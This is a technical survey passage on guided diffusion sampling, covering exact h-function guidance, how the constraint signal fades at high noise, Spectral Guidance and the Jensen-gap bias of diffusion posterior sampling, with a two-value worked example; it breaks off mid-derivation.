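# Estimation error in early denoising steps and the limits of constraint enforcement in guided diffusion sampling

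## How guided diffusion works and what enforcing a constraint means

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns from a collection of images, sounds or molecules and then produces new ones by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Each removal is called a denoising step, and a run may take fifty steps or a thousand. On its own, the model produces samples in roughly the proportions of its training data. Users often want something narrower, such as a molecule that passes a chemical filter or a simulated market in which prices crash. Guidance is a common way to get this. At each denoising step, the sampler adds a term that pushes the sample toward the desired condition, without changing the trained network.

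The guidance that would produce exactly the right samples has a known formula, but in most applications nobody can evaluate it, so practical methods use an estimate. Early in a run the sample is almost all noise and provides little information for the estimate. Correct but weak guidance does no harm at that stage, but wrong guidance may introduce an error that later steps cannot correct. Distinguishing these two cases requires the equations for noising, denoising and conditioning.

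### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from the opposite process, the gradual destruction of clean data. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, pass a clean sample x_0 through T small steps, each of which shrinks it slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one can jump straight to any step:

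x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

Here ᾱ_t, the signal fraction, is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t. It falls from 1 for clean data to nearly 0 for pure noise. Ho and colleagues use T = 1000 steps and let β_t rise linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which puts ᾱ_t at about 0.52 when t = 250, 0.08 when t = 500 and 0.00004 at the end. The clean sample then has a weight of only √ᾱ_t ≈ 0.006, so x_T is nearly a draw from a standard normal distribution. Generation runs backward, from T to 0, so its early steps have large t and a low signal fraction.

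Removing noise takes knowledge of where plausible noisy samples lie. Write p_t for the density of noisy samples at step t. Its score, ∇ log p_t(x), is the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction where samples become more probable fastest. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, drew on a 1982 theorem by Anderson to show that the noising process, in the limit of infinitely small steps, has a reverse that depends on the data only through the score. In discrete form, one denoising step is

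x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t · ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z, with z drawn from N(0, I)

The step moves the sample toward higher density, undoes a little of the shrinkage and adds a small amount of fresh noise. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) emphasises that once the noise schedule is chosen, the score is the only unknown. The network has to supply it. To train the network, Ho and colleagues take a clean sample, pick a random t, add noise by the first formula and penalise the squared error of the network's guess at ε. The best possible guess is the average noise given x_t, and dividing that average by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives the score, so a noise predictor and a score model differ only by a known factor at each t.

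### Tweedie's formula

The score also gives an estimate of the finished sample. Many clean samples x_0 could have produced the same noisy x_t, and the estimate is their average, weighted by the probability of each given x_t. This average is the posterior mean, E[x_0 | x_t].

The density p_t is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred at √ᾱ_t · x_0 for each clean sample x_0. At a point x, the gradient of a bump equals its height times (√ᾱ_t · x_0 − x)/(1 − ᾱ_t). Averaging over x_0 and dividing by p_t(x) turns the gradient into the score and the unknown x_0 into its posterior mean:

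∇ log p_t(x) = (√ᾱ_t · E[x_0 | x_t = x] − x) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

Solving for the posterior mean gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t = x] = (x + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p_t(x)) / √ᾱ_t

Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, trace the idea to a 1956 paper by Robbins, who credited it to Tweedie. They trace the Gaussian version to Miyasawa in 1961. The idea is attractive because it takes only one call to the network to get the estimate at any noise level.

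The posterior mean is an average of plausible samples, but it need not be plausible itself. Averaging many different faces, for example, produces a blur. The formula also divides by √ᾱ_t, so an error in the learned score enters the posterior mean multiplied by (1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this factor is about 0.7 at t = 250, 3.3 at t = 500 and nearly 160 at t = 1000, the first denoising step.

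### From Bayes' rule to exact guidance

Let C be the set of finished samples that meet the constraint. The h-function is the probability that a noisy sample will end up there:

h_t(x) = Pr(x_0 ∈ C | x_t = x)

Bayes' rule then gives the density of those noisy samples that came from C:

p_t(x | C) = p_t(x) · h_t(x) / Pr(x_0 ∈ C)

Take logarithms and then the gradient in x. The denominator is a constant and drops out, which leaves

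∇ log p_t(x | C) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x)

The pretrained model already supplies the first term on the right. The second term is exact guidance. A sampler that uses their sum as the score in each denoising step reverses the noising process for samples in C rather than for all the data.

Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, derive the same term from the sampler's transition probabilities. Among runs that finish in C, the unguided model's probability of moving from x to x′ is multiplied by h(x′)/h(x), with each h taken at its own noise level. Moves that raise the chance of finishing in C therefore become more likely. As the steps shrink, this reweighting, known as Doob's h-transform, becomes an extra drift proportional to ∇ log h.

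Guo and colleagues prove that the transformed process ends in the model's own output distribution restricted to C. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, prove the corresponding result for the data distribution and show that it holds at every noise level. Neither theorem requires the guidance to have a minimum strength. Both hold even though exact guidance is weak early in sampling, when most noisy samples could still end up inside or outside C.

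The theorems require the sampler to draw x_T from noise reweighted by h_T, with density p_T(x | C), but in practice everyone draws it from plain noise. Jaiswal and Farooque bound the resulting error. The total variation distance between the two starting distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is the average of |h_T − Pr(C)| divided by 2·Pr(C). It goes to zero as noising erases the clean sample, though more slowly for rare constraints because Pr(C) is in the denominator. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain that, from a fixed starting point, the h-transform yields the ordinary distribution of endpoints from that point, reweighted by the constraint, so every endpoint still lies in C. If everything else is exact, starting from plain noise therefore changes how often each satisfying sample appears but produces no violations.

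Some samplers leave out the fresh noise and follow a deterministic path, while keeping the same distribution at each noise level. *h-Flow* (2026), a paper on image editing, states that the h-transform is undefined for these samplers because each state has only one possible next state, which leaves nothing to reweight. The conditional score is still defined, and Jaiswal and Farooque note that a deterministic sampler with that score and the right start passes through the same conditional distributions.

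Exact guidance is impractical to compute in most applications because h averages over every clean sample that could have produced x_t. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that estimating this average by brute force requires running the rest of the denoising process many times at every step. Jaiswal and Farooque did this once, as a check on a small model of handwritten digits, with 1,000 runs from each noisy image. At t = 900, that comes to 900,000 network evaluations for one image at one noise level.

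Classifier guidance trains a classifier on noisy samples and uses the gradient of its log-probability for the wanted label. Classifier-free guidance trains one network both with and without the label and uses the difference between its two scores. Training-free guidance adds no new network and differentiates a scoring function applied to an estimate of the finished sample, as diffusion posterior sampling does with the posterior mean. Users of all three methods commonly multiply the guidance term by a scale above 1, which makes it differ from the exact term.

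### Hard and soft constraints

Guo and colleagues define a hard constraint as an event that the generated sample satisfies with probability one. They have in mind physical laws and safety-critical systems in which no violation is tolerable. A soft constraint makes violations less likely. It multiplies the density of finished samples by a weight that favours some over others, so a sample with a small positive weight can still appear.

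One formula covers both soft and hard constraints. If w(x_0) is the weight of a finished sample, the h-function becomes the expected weight, E[w(x_0) | x_t = x], and a hard constraint is the case where w is 1 inside C and 0 outside. Some hard constraints are narrower. In *SDDBMs* (2026), which concerns diffusion processes with prescribed endpoints, the soft version reweights the distribution of endpoints and the hard version pins the process to one endpoint. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023) similarly requires some measurement of a finished protein design to equal a given value exactly, and the constraint softens when the measurement is noisy. For continuous data, an exact equality usually has probability zero, so h must then be a probability density instead of a probability.

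Hardness is a property of the target, so a sampler targeting a hard constraint with a poor estimate of h will still produce violations. The usual measure is the satisfaction rate, the fraction of finished samples that meet the constraint. The base rate is the same fraction for the model without guidance. Both are measured with a verifier, a program or model that checks finished samples. Jaiswal and Farooque use simple programs for some constraints, such as whether an image's mean colour saturation is below a threshold, and a separately trained classifier for others, such as whether a digit is a 3. When they use a classifier, its mistakes affect the measured rates.

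Rejection sampling is the obvious alternative to guidance. It runs the unguided model and discards every sample that fails the check, so it meets the constraint as reliably as the verifier can test it. The average number of runs per accepted sample is one divided by the base rate. One of Jaiswal and Farooque's constraints has a base rate of 1.7%, which means about 59 runs. Rejection sampling also keeps the accepted samples in their original proportions. A high satisfaction rate does not guarantee this, because a sampler that always returned the same acceptable image would score 100%.

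### Where error enters

For unguided diffusion, Mirafzali and Marinescu attribute the distance between the data and the model's output to three sources of error. The sampler starts from a standard normal distribution instead of the true p_T, uses a learned score instead of the exact one, and moves in steps of finite size. A longer noising process shrinks the starting error exponentially, but in the bounds they review, the contribution of score error grows with the square root of the process's length. Guidance adds a fourth source, error in the h-function, and also changes the correct starting distribution.

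The three older errors are large enough to affect base rates noticeably. In QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, 35.3% of the training molecules pass a filter that Jaiswal and Farooque built from molecular weight and hydrogen-bond counts. Molecules generated by a published diffusion model for this kind of molecule pass 54.3% of the time with one unguided sampler and 66.9% with another. With an exact score and infinitely fine steps, both samplers would have given about 35%. A satisfaction rate after guidance therefore means little without the same sampler's base rate.

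The sampler uses ∇ log h, which equals ∇h/h, and Guo and colleagues stress that an accurate estimate of h does not ensure an accurate estimate of this ratio. Where h is close to zero, a small error in h becomes a large error in the guidance. The designer must also choose whether to estimate h as the probability of success under the data or under the model's own denoising process. Jaiswal and Farooque show that the gap between these two probabilities depends on the score error, so an imperfect score can distort the guidance as well as the denoising itself.

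Finite steps cause a separate problem for hard constraints. As the noise vanishes, h approaches 1 inside C and 0 outside, so the exact push changes very sharply near the boundary of C. A sampler that holds the push constant over a step can overshoot or fall short there.

### A two-value example

Suppose a clean sample is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the constraint is x_0 = +1, so the base rate is 50%. Every quantity in this example has a closed form. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) uses the same two-point data set to study when a sample settles on one of its possible values.

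At signal fraction ᾱ the noisy density is the average of two Gaussian bumps with variance 1 − ᾱ, centred at +√ᾱ and −√ᾱ. At a point x, the first bump is exp(2ax) times as high as the second, where

a = √ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)

Because the two clean values are equally likely, this ratio is also the odds that +1 lies behind x. Turning odds into a probability gives

h(x) = (1 + tanh(ax)) / 2

where tanh is the S-shaped function that rises from −1 through 0 to +1. The posterior mean is +1 with weight h and −1 with weight 1 − h, so

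E[x_0 | x_t = x] = tanh(ax)

At x = 1 and ᾱ = 0.5, a is 1.41, the posterior mean is 0.89 and h is 0.94. The score there is −0.74, so Tweedie's formula gives (1 − 0.5 × 0.74)/0.71 ≈ 0.89, which matches the posterior mean. At ᾱ = 0.01, the same x gives a posterior mean of 0.10 and an h of 0.55.

Plain noise is almost the correct starting distribution in this example. At the end of Ho and colleagues' schedule, the total variation distance between the two is about 0.0025, and because only one output is acceptable, this error cannot change the proportions of acceptable outputs. The posterior mean approximates the finished sample less well. Finished samples are always +1 or −1, but Tweedie's formula gives tanh(ax), which lies strictly between them at every noise level, so an exact sampler would never produce that value.

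## How much a noisy sample reveals about the constraint

When the signal fraction in the two-value example drops from 0.5 to 0.01, h at x = 1 falls from 0.94 to 0.55, close to the base rate of 0.50. For every constraint and data set, h flattens toward the base rate as noise increases, and exact guidance, which follows the slope of log h, becomes weak. The noise causes this, so even a perfect estimator of h could not prevent it.

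### Why the signal fades

Jaiswal and Farooque measure the signal by the variance of h across noisy samples. Without noise, h is 1 for samples that meet the constraint and 0 for the rest, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the data that meets the constraint. If h were the same for every noisy sample, its variance would be zero and it could not guide sampling.

The mean of h equals p at every noise level, because averaging a conditional probability over all noisy samples gives the unconditional one. The variance of h never rises with noise. Adding noise to a cleaner sample x_s produces a noisier one, x_t, so h at x_t is the average of h over every x_s that could have produced it, and an average can't vary more than the values that go into it.

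The variance is also at most √(I/2). Here I is the mutual information between x_0 and x_t, a measure of how much the noisy sample narrows down the clean one. Whether a sample meets the constraint depends only on x_0, so x_t cannot carry more information about the constraint than about x_0. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how far h can stray from p on average. For data with d coordinates and mean squared length m,

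I ≤ (d/2) · log(1 + ᾱ_t · m / ((1 − ᾱ_t) · d))

and the right-hand side goes to zero with ᾱ_t, whatever the constraint.

For images, this bound proves that the signal eventually vanishes but is too loose to show when. For example, about one in ten of the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST is a 3, so if the constraint is that the digit is a 3, the variance cannot exceed 0.09. With pixel values between −1 and 1, the bound at t = 900 on Ho and colleagues' schedule is still about 0.23, which is above that maximum.

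A second bound applies to the guidance term directly. The calculation that led to Tweedie's formula, repeated for the clean samples in C alone, gives

∇ log h_t(x) = √ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · (E[x_0 | x_t = x, x_0 ∈ C] − E[x_0 | x_t = x])

Exact guidance therefore points from the average of all clean samples that could have produced x toward the average of those that meet the constraint. These averages can be no further apart than D, the distance between the two most distant clean samples (the diameter of the data), so the norm of exact guidance is at most √ᾱ_t · D / (1 − ᾱ_t). The factor multiplying D is about 1.5 at t = 250, 0.3 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1000. It is the reciprocal of the factor by which Tweedie's formula magnifies errors in the score, so the bound on exact guidance shrinks by the same factor as the posterior mean's sensitivity to those errors grows.

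In the two-value example, h = (1 + tanh(ax))/2 has mean 1/2, so its variance is a quarter of the average of tanh²(ax). At ᾱ = 0.01, a is 0.101 and tanh(ax) is nearly equal to ax. Since x has variance 1, the average is about 0.01 and the variance of h is about 0.0025, or 1% of its maximum of 0.25. At ᾱ = 0.5, the variance of h is about 0.14. Exact guidance is a(1 − tanh(ax)), which equals 0.09 at x = 1 and ᾱ = 0.01, while the unguided score there is about −1.0.

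### Measurements on images

Jaiswal and Farooque trained a small network to estimate h for the digit 3 on MNIST and applied it to noised test images. Between t = 100 and t = 900, the variance of its output fell 492-fold and the mean norm of the guidance fell from 2.32 to 0.225. The diameter bound at t = 900 is about 0.93, roughly four times the measured norm. At t = 100 the bound is above 500, which makes it useless, because it diverges as the noise vanishes.

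They repeated the variance measurement on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with the constraint that more than 5% of an image's pixels are distinctly red. Without noise, the variance of the learned h was 0.15, compared with about 0.20 for a perfect estimate. It fell to 0.0003 at t = 900.

A network that had failed to find the signal would also give nearly constant output. Jaiswal and Farooque helped to rule this out by running the model unguided 1,000 times from each noisy digit. Half of their 50 test images were 3s. When the runs started at t = 100, half of the finished digits were 3s, as one would expect if the noise had changed little. The share fell to 36% from t = 400, 23% from t = 500 and 11% from t = 900. The same model produced 3s 10.8% of the time from pure noise, so by t = 900 the high share of 3s among the original images had almost no effect.

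The signal appears earlier for some constraints than for others. The same paper reports results for classifiers trained on noised CIFAR-10 images for four constraints, including the red-pixel one and one that requires the top half of the image to be clearly brighter than the bottom half. At t = 500, the brightness classifier was right 90.9% of the time, against 75.5% for always predicting no. The red-pixel classifier was right 77.5% of the time, against 73.2%. By t = 750, all four classifiers were within 1.3 percentage points of always predicting no. But accuracy understates the remaining signal. Distinguishing an h of 0.4 from an h of 0.1 doesn't improve accuracy, because the best prediction is no in both cases, but guidance can use that difference.

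These measurements concern samples made by adding fresh noise to data. With a deterministic sampler, x_T already determines the finished image, so in principle every property of the image can be predicted from the first noisy sample. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, tested how much of this information a neural network can learn to extract. They generated hundreds of thousands of images with a deterministic sampler and trained classifiers to predict properties of each finished image from earlier points in its sampling run. The classifiers beat chance even on the initial noise. When predicting whether a generated face was smiling, they were up to 14.4 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on ordinary noised images at the same noise level.

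A predictor trained on a deterministic sampler's own runs can therefore predict more accurately than h whether a run will satisfy the constraint, which could help a user choose promising starting noise. Such a predictor does not make exact guidance stronger, because h depends only on the noising process and is the same for deterministic and stochastic samplers.

### Spectral Guidance

The variance of h describes how one constraint loses its signal. Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, analyse all constraints together and turn the analysis into a guidance method. They start from the conditional-expectation operator T_t, which takes any function f of the clean sample and returns the best estimate of its value from the noisy one:

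(T_t f)(x) = E[f(x_0) | x_t = x]

If f is 1 inside C and 0 outside, the result is h. If f is one coordinate of x_0, the result is that coordinate of the posterior mean.

The operator T_t is linear, and for data confined to a bounded region it has a singular value decomposition. The decomposition consists of functions ψ_k of the clean sample, functions φ_k of the noisy sample, and singular values σ_k with T_t ψ_k = σ_k · φ_k. All the functions have mean square 1, so σ_k measures how much of ψ_k one can recover after noising. The largest singular value is always 1 and belongs to the constant function, which noise cannot affect. The others lie between 0 and 1.

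Jaiswal and Farooque connect these singular values to the variance of h:

Var(h) = Σ σ_k² · c_k², summed over k ≥ 2

where c_k is the average over the data of ψ_k times the constraint's 0-or-1 indicator. A constraint keeps its signal at high noise if it depends mainly on functions with large singular values. In the two-value example there is only one function besides the constant, the value x_0 itself. Its squared singular value at ᾱ = 0.01 is about 0.01 and its coefficient is 1/2, which again gives a variance of 0.0025.

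Moreira and colleagues also solve the case of Gaussian data exactly. For a linear function along a principal direction in which the data have variance ρ, the squared singular value is

σ² = ᾱ_t · ρ / (ᾱ_t · ρ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

At ᾱ = 0.01, the signal accounts for a fraction 0.29 of the noisy sample's variance in a component whose data variance is 40, but only 0.01 in a component whose data variance is 1. Large-scale differences between samples have higher variance than fine detail, so they survive more noise.

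As ᾱ_t goes to zero, so does every singular value except the first. x_t carries information about x_0 only if different clean samples produce different distributions of noisy ones, and at high noise all of these distributions approach the same standard normal. Moreira and colleagues make this precise by showing that, for k ≥ 2, σ_k² is at most the average chi-squared divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the noisy distribution from one clean sample and the overall noisy distribution.

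Using the decomposition for guidance requires the functions φ_k. To obtain them, a network is trained to produce features that agree between two copies of the same image with independently added noise. A normalisation step keeps the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, so the network cannot succeed by returning a constant. The best possible features provably span the same space as the φ_k with the largest singular values. Training needs no labels, and the user chooses a constraint afterwards. Each feature's weight is the average of its product with the constraint's label over a set of reference images. The weighted sum of the features estimates h at any noisy sample, and dividing the gradient of this estimate by its value gives the guidance.

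With 512 features on CIFAR-10, the method produced an image of the requested class 89.4% of the time, as judged by a separate classifier. The best of six training-free methods reached 52.0%, diffusion posterior sampling 50.1% and the unguided model 10.0%. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, the method needed about 11 hours of preparation on a graphics processor. Each guided step then took 21.7 milliseconds, compared with 81.2 for the training-free method that reached 52.0% on CIFAR-10.

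The 37-point gap reflects several differences between the methods. Spectral Guidance learns from noised images at every noise level and uses labelled reference images, while its competitors apply a classifier for clean images to the posterior mean. Conventional classifier guidance, which trains on noised images with task-specific labels, was more accurate than Spectral Guidance at equal image quality. The advantage of Spectral Guidance over the methods that use clean-image classifiers also varies by data set. It scored 91.5% against 75.2% for combinations of gender and age on CelebA-HQ, and 41.6% against 40.9% on four ImageNet classes.

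Moreira and colleagues suggest that the gap on CIFAR-10 may be large because the dataset's singular values collapse midway through noising, leaving no stable signal in the early denoising steps. The smaller gap on CelebA-HQ fits this explanation, since that dataset's signal lasts to higher noise levels.

The method suits broad properties such as class or hair shape, but it can adjust only as many independent features as it has learned. Filling in half of a 256-by-256 colour image imposes 98,304 separate conditions. For such problems, the method is presented as a complement to those based on the posterior mean.

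### The noise levels where guidance works

Moreira and colleagues found that the squared singular values drop rapidly from near 1 to near 0 as t increases, around t = 400 on CIFAR-10 and around t = 700 on CelebA-HQ. Jaiswal and Farooque retrained the CIFAR-10 network from the published code and found a similar decline, although the strongest features lasted somewhat longer. The 16 largest values averaged 0.91 for t between 300 and 400, 0.56 between 500 and 600, and 0.05 from 800 on.

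Image size may account for part of the difference between the two data sets. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, calculate how well a noisy sample reveals its class when the two classes are equally common Gaussian clouds. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the true class has mean λ/2 and variance λ, where λ is the squared distance between the centres of the two noisy clouds divided by their variance. When λ is far below 1, the random variation in the log odds is much larger than their mean.

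If two classes differ by a fixed amount per pixel, λ grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a larger image can carry the same evidence at a lower signal fraction. CelebA-HQ images have 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the signal fraction is about 0.007 at the CelebA-HQ transition (t = 700) and about 0.20 at the CIFAR-10 transition (t = 400). The larger images therefore have the lower signal fraction, as expected, though faces and mixed photographs differ in many other ways.

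Moreira and colleagues ran a sliding-window experiment to find out when guidance is effective. For each of a series of noise levels τ along the schedule, they generated images with guidance switched on only for t between τ − 100 and τ + 100, and counted how many had the requested property. Guidance was most effective when the guidance window fell in the transition. At higher noise the sample holds too little information about the property, and at lower noise it has passed its critical window, the range of noise levels in which it becomes committed to one kind of output.

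Other researchers also find the middle of the run important. Handke, Koulischer and Raya (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, found that information about an image's class enters the sample fastest at intermediate noise levels, and that the exact point differs between classes. Mirafzali and Marinescu report in their survey that guidance helps most at intermediate noise.

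Small pushes may not explain the poor results from early windows. According to Jaiswal and Farooque, the published Spectral Guidance sampler rescales each sample's guidance gradient to a norm between 0.1 and 0.3. If the window experiment used the same rule, the early pushes were substantial but still had little effect. This is plausible because even a well-aimed push barely changes the chance of success where h is nearly flat.

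### Why weak guidance need not break a constraint

Since exact guidance is so weak early on, a sampler might leave it out in the early steps. Suppose it runs unguided from t = T down to some level s and then uses exact guidance. At level s its samples follow the unguided distribution p_s instead of the correct p_s(x | C). Every finished sample still meets the constraint, even though some may seem unable to at level s.

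The reason is the same as for a sampler that starts from plain noise. At any point, exact guidance only reweights the endpoints that the unguided model could reach from there, giving zero weight to those outside C. Adding Gaussian noise to any clean sample can produce any point, so some endpoints in C are always reachable.

The missing guidance does change which acceptable samples appear. Jaiswal and Farooque's bound for starting from plain noise applies here with s in place of T, so the total variation distance between the distribution of finished samples and the correct one is at most the average of |h_s − p| divided by 2p. That average cannot exceed the standard deviation of h_s. For the red-pixel constraint on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation at t = 900 is about 0.017 and p is 0.27. If the learned h is accurate, leaving out guidance above t = 900 would change the probability of any set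 of outputs by no more than about 3 percentage points.

Waiting longer to start guidance can badly distort the mix of outputs. Suppose the data consist of two equally common groups, A and B, and that 90% of A but only 10% of B meets the constraint. A correct sampler would draw 90% of its output from A. If guidance begins only after each sample has settled into one of the groups, only half the output comes from A, which is 40 points too low, even though every sample meets the constraint.

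The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **An exact h at every level below s.** If the score is imperfect, this must be the probability of success under the model's own denoising process.
- **Guidance at its exact strength and infinitely small steps.** A sampler with finite steps can end up on the wrong side of the boundary.
- **A base rate above zero and noise that can reach every point.** Otherwise h could be zero at some noisy samples, and no push could rescue them.

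When these conditions nearly hold, weak early guidance does no visible harm. Jaiswal and Farooque computed h exactly for a two-dimensional example with eight Gaussian clusters. The constraint was a half-plane with a base rate of 37.5%. All 2,000 samples with exact guidance ended inside it, compared with 38.6% of unguided samples, even though h was nearly flat at high noise. With learned estimates on CIFAR-10 and the guidance scale set to its theoretical value of 1, constraint satisfaction reached only 80.3% for red pixels and 90.9% for brightness.

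Starting guidance late also makes the remaining task harder. In the two-value example, a sample at x = −1 with ᾱ = 0.5 has an h of 0.06, and exact guidance there is 2.67, about 17 times its size at x = +1. If guidance begins only at ᾱ = 0.99, the same x has an h of about 10⁻⁸⁶. Exact guidance would still bring the sample across to +1, but single-precision arithmetic rounds an h that small to zero. Jaiswal and Farooque's MNIST estimates give an idea of how quickly this problem develops. None of 5,000 noised test digits had an estimated h below 0.01 at t = 700 or above, but 21.6% did at t = 500 and 89% at t = 50.

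In theory, the same argument applies even after a wrong early push, because it requires only that guidance be exact from level s onward, however the sample got there. In practice the later guidance is always approximate, so a wrong push can do more harm than a missing one. Without early guidance, the sample stays where the unguided model would have taken it, among noisy samples like those in the network's training. A wrong push can move it to places where the learned score and the estimate of h are unreliable, or where h is so small that the remaining steps cannot bring the sample back.

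## Scoring the average clean sample: the approximation in diffusion posterior sampling

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) is one of the most popular ways to guide a pretrained model without further training, but it can push samples in the wrong direction early in a run. It approximates exact guidance by scoring the posterior mean, which is the average of the clean samples that could have produced the current noisy one, in place of the unknown finished sample. Late in a run, these clean samples are usually so alike that their average represents them well, but early on they differ almost as much as the training data do.

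### One guided step

Chung, Kim and colleagues introduced the method in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022). In an inverse problem, a user has an incomplete or degraded measurement y of an unknown image and wants plausible images that fit it. The measurement follows y = A(x_0) + noise, where A is a known operation such as blurring and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_y. The loss

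L(x_0) = ‖y − A(x_0)‖² / (2σ_y²)

measures how badly a finished image fits. The corresponding weight is w(x_0) = exp(−L(x_0)), a soft constraint that becomes hard as σ_y goes to zero. For other constraints, L can be any loss with a gradient, such as the negative log-probability that a classifier assigns to the wanted label.

To get from x_t to x_{t−1}, the sampler goes through four operations:

1. Run the network on x_t and apply Tweedie's formula to obtain the posterior mean, m(x_t).
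2. Evaluate the loss at m(x_t).
3. Differentiate that loss with respect to x_t. Since m(x_t) comes out of the network, this requires backpropagation through the network.
4. Take the ordinary denoising step from x_t, then subtract the gradient times a step size.

Exact guidance for this soft constraint is the gradient of log E[exp(−L(x_0)) | x_t = x]. DPS computes the gradient of −L(m(x)) instead. The two would agree if

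E[exp(−L(x_0)) | x_t = x] = exp(−L(m(x)))

held at every x. The left side averages a function over all the possible clean samples, and the right side applies the function to the average clean sample. They are equal when only one clean sample is possible, and rarely otherwise. The attraction of the right side is its price, one forward and one backward pass through the network per step.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil use a known identity to put the DPS push in a revealing form. The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to x_t equals √ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) times the posterior covariance, the matrix Cov(x_0 | x_t) that describes how the possible clean samples vary around their mean. By the chain rule,

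DPS guidance = −√ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov(x_0 | x_t) · ∇L(m)

For a hard constraint, the exact guidance term is the same leading factor times the displacement from the posterior mean to the average of the clean samples that satisfy the constraint. DPS in effect estimates this displacement from the slope of the loss at the posterior mean and the spread of clean samples around that mean.

### Bounds on the Jensen gap

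The difference E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) is the Jensen gap of the function f. Here X is a random clean sample given x_t, with mean m. Suppose the curvature of f never exceeds M in absolute value in any direction. Expanding f around m gives

f(X) = f(m) + ∇f(m) · (X − m) + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ (M/2) · ‖X − m‖²

Averaging over X removes the linear term, because X − m averages to zero. It also turns ‖X − m‖² into the trace of the posterior covariance, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Hence

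|E[f(X)] − f(m)| ≤ (M/2) · tr Cov(x_0 | x_t)

The approximation is therefore good when f is nearly linear over the region containing the possible clean samples. When f is the weight exp(−L) for a direct measurement of a single number, M is 1/σ_y², so the bound grows and becomes less informative as the constraint gets stricter (smaller σ_y).

Chung and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the approximation's error, using the steepest slope of the likelihood and the average distance of X from its mean. Their constant for the slope is correct at σ_y = 1 but goes to zero as σ_y does. The actual steepest slope of a one-dimensional Gaussian density is about 0.24/σ_y², which grows without limit as σ_y shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for nearly noiseless measurements, which come closest to hard constraints.

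The same expansion also gives a lower bound. If f curves upward by at least β in every direction, the gap is at least (β/2) · tr Cov(x_0 | x_t). Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove this for a Gaussian posterior in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, taking f to be the loss itself. The trace adds up one variance per coordinate, so they conclude that the gap grows in proportion to the dimension and is very large for images. They argue that this error pushes samples away from the region where samples at that noise level normally lie.

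That conclusion needs a further step, because guidance depends on the gap's slope, not its size. With Gaussian data and a quadratic loss, the gap in L is the same at every x_t, so even a large gap has no effect on guidance. The error in this case arises because exact guidance averages exp(−L) rather than L. Burns and Fridovich-Keil similarly object that the upper bound of Chung and colleagues limits the error in the likelihood but not in its gradient.

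### Why the average misleads at high noise

As the signal fraction goes to zero, every clean sample becomes a possible source of x_t, and the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the whole data set. For Gaussian data, a direction with variance ρ has posterior variance ρ(1 − ᾱ_t)/(ᾱ_t · ρ + 1 − ᾱ_t). With ρ = 40, the posterior variance is about 28 at ᾱ_t = 0.01 and 0.11 at ᾱ_t = 0.9.

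At high noise, a classifier trained on sharp photographs is applied to a blurred average of many different images, and its gradient may have little to do with what would make a real image satisfy the constraint. Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, faced this problem when guiding a robot controller with a network that scores actions. They use guidance only in the last few denoising steps, partly because the predicted clean action can be far from any plausible one when noise is high.

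The average clean sample can also satisfy a constraint that every real sample violates. If the constraint in the two-value example were |x_0| < 0.5, the posterior mean at x = 0 would satisfy it, although no finished sample could. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to prove in general that the approximation is biased. Suppose the weight reaches its maximum at some clean sample that is also the posterior mean of some x_t. DPS then assigns that x_t the maximum weight. The true value is an average that includes lower weights, so it must be smaller. The two values can agree everywhere only if the weight is constant, and a constant weight provides no guidance.

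A yes/no constraint poses a more basic difficulty. The gradient of its 0-or-1 weight is zero everywhere except on the boundary of C, where it doesn't exist. The exact h-function is still smooth because it averages the weight over the possible clean samples, which blurs the boundary. DPS skips this averaging, so it loses the smoothness. The user has to supply a smooth substitute, such as a distance to C or a classifier's confidence, and choose its strength, which the original constraint did not require.

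### The two-value example

To guide toward x_0 = +1 with DPS, we can use the penalty L(x_0) = (λ/2)(x_0 − 1)², which is 0 at +1 and 2λ at −1. For λ = 100, −1 has a weight of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the exact guidance for this penalty is practically the same as for the hard constraint.

The posterior mean is tanh(ax) and the posterior variance is V = 1 − tanh²(ax). Differentiating L(tanh(ax)) gives

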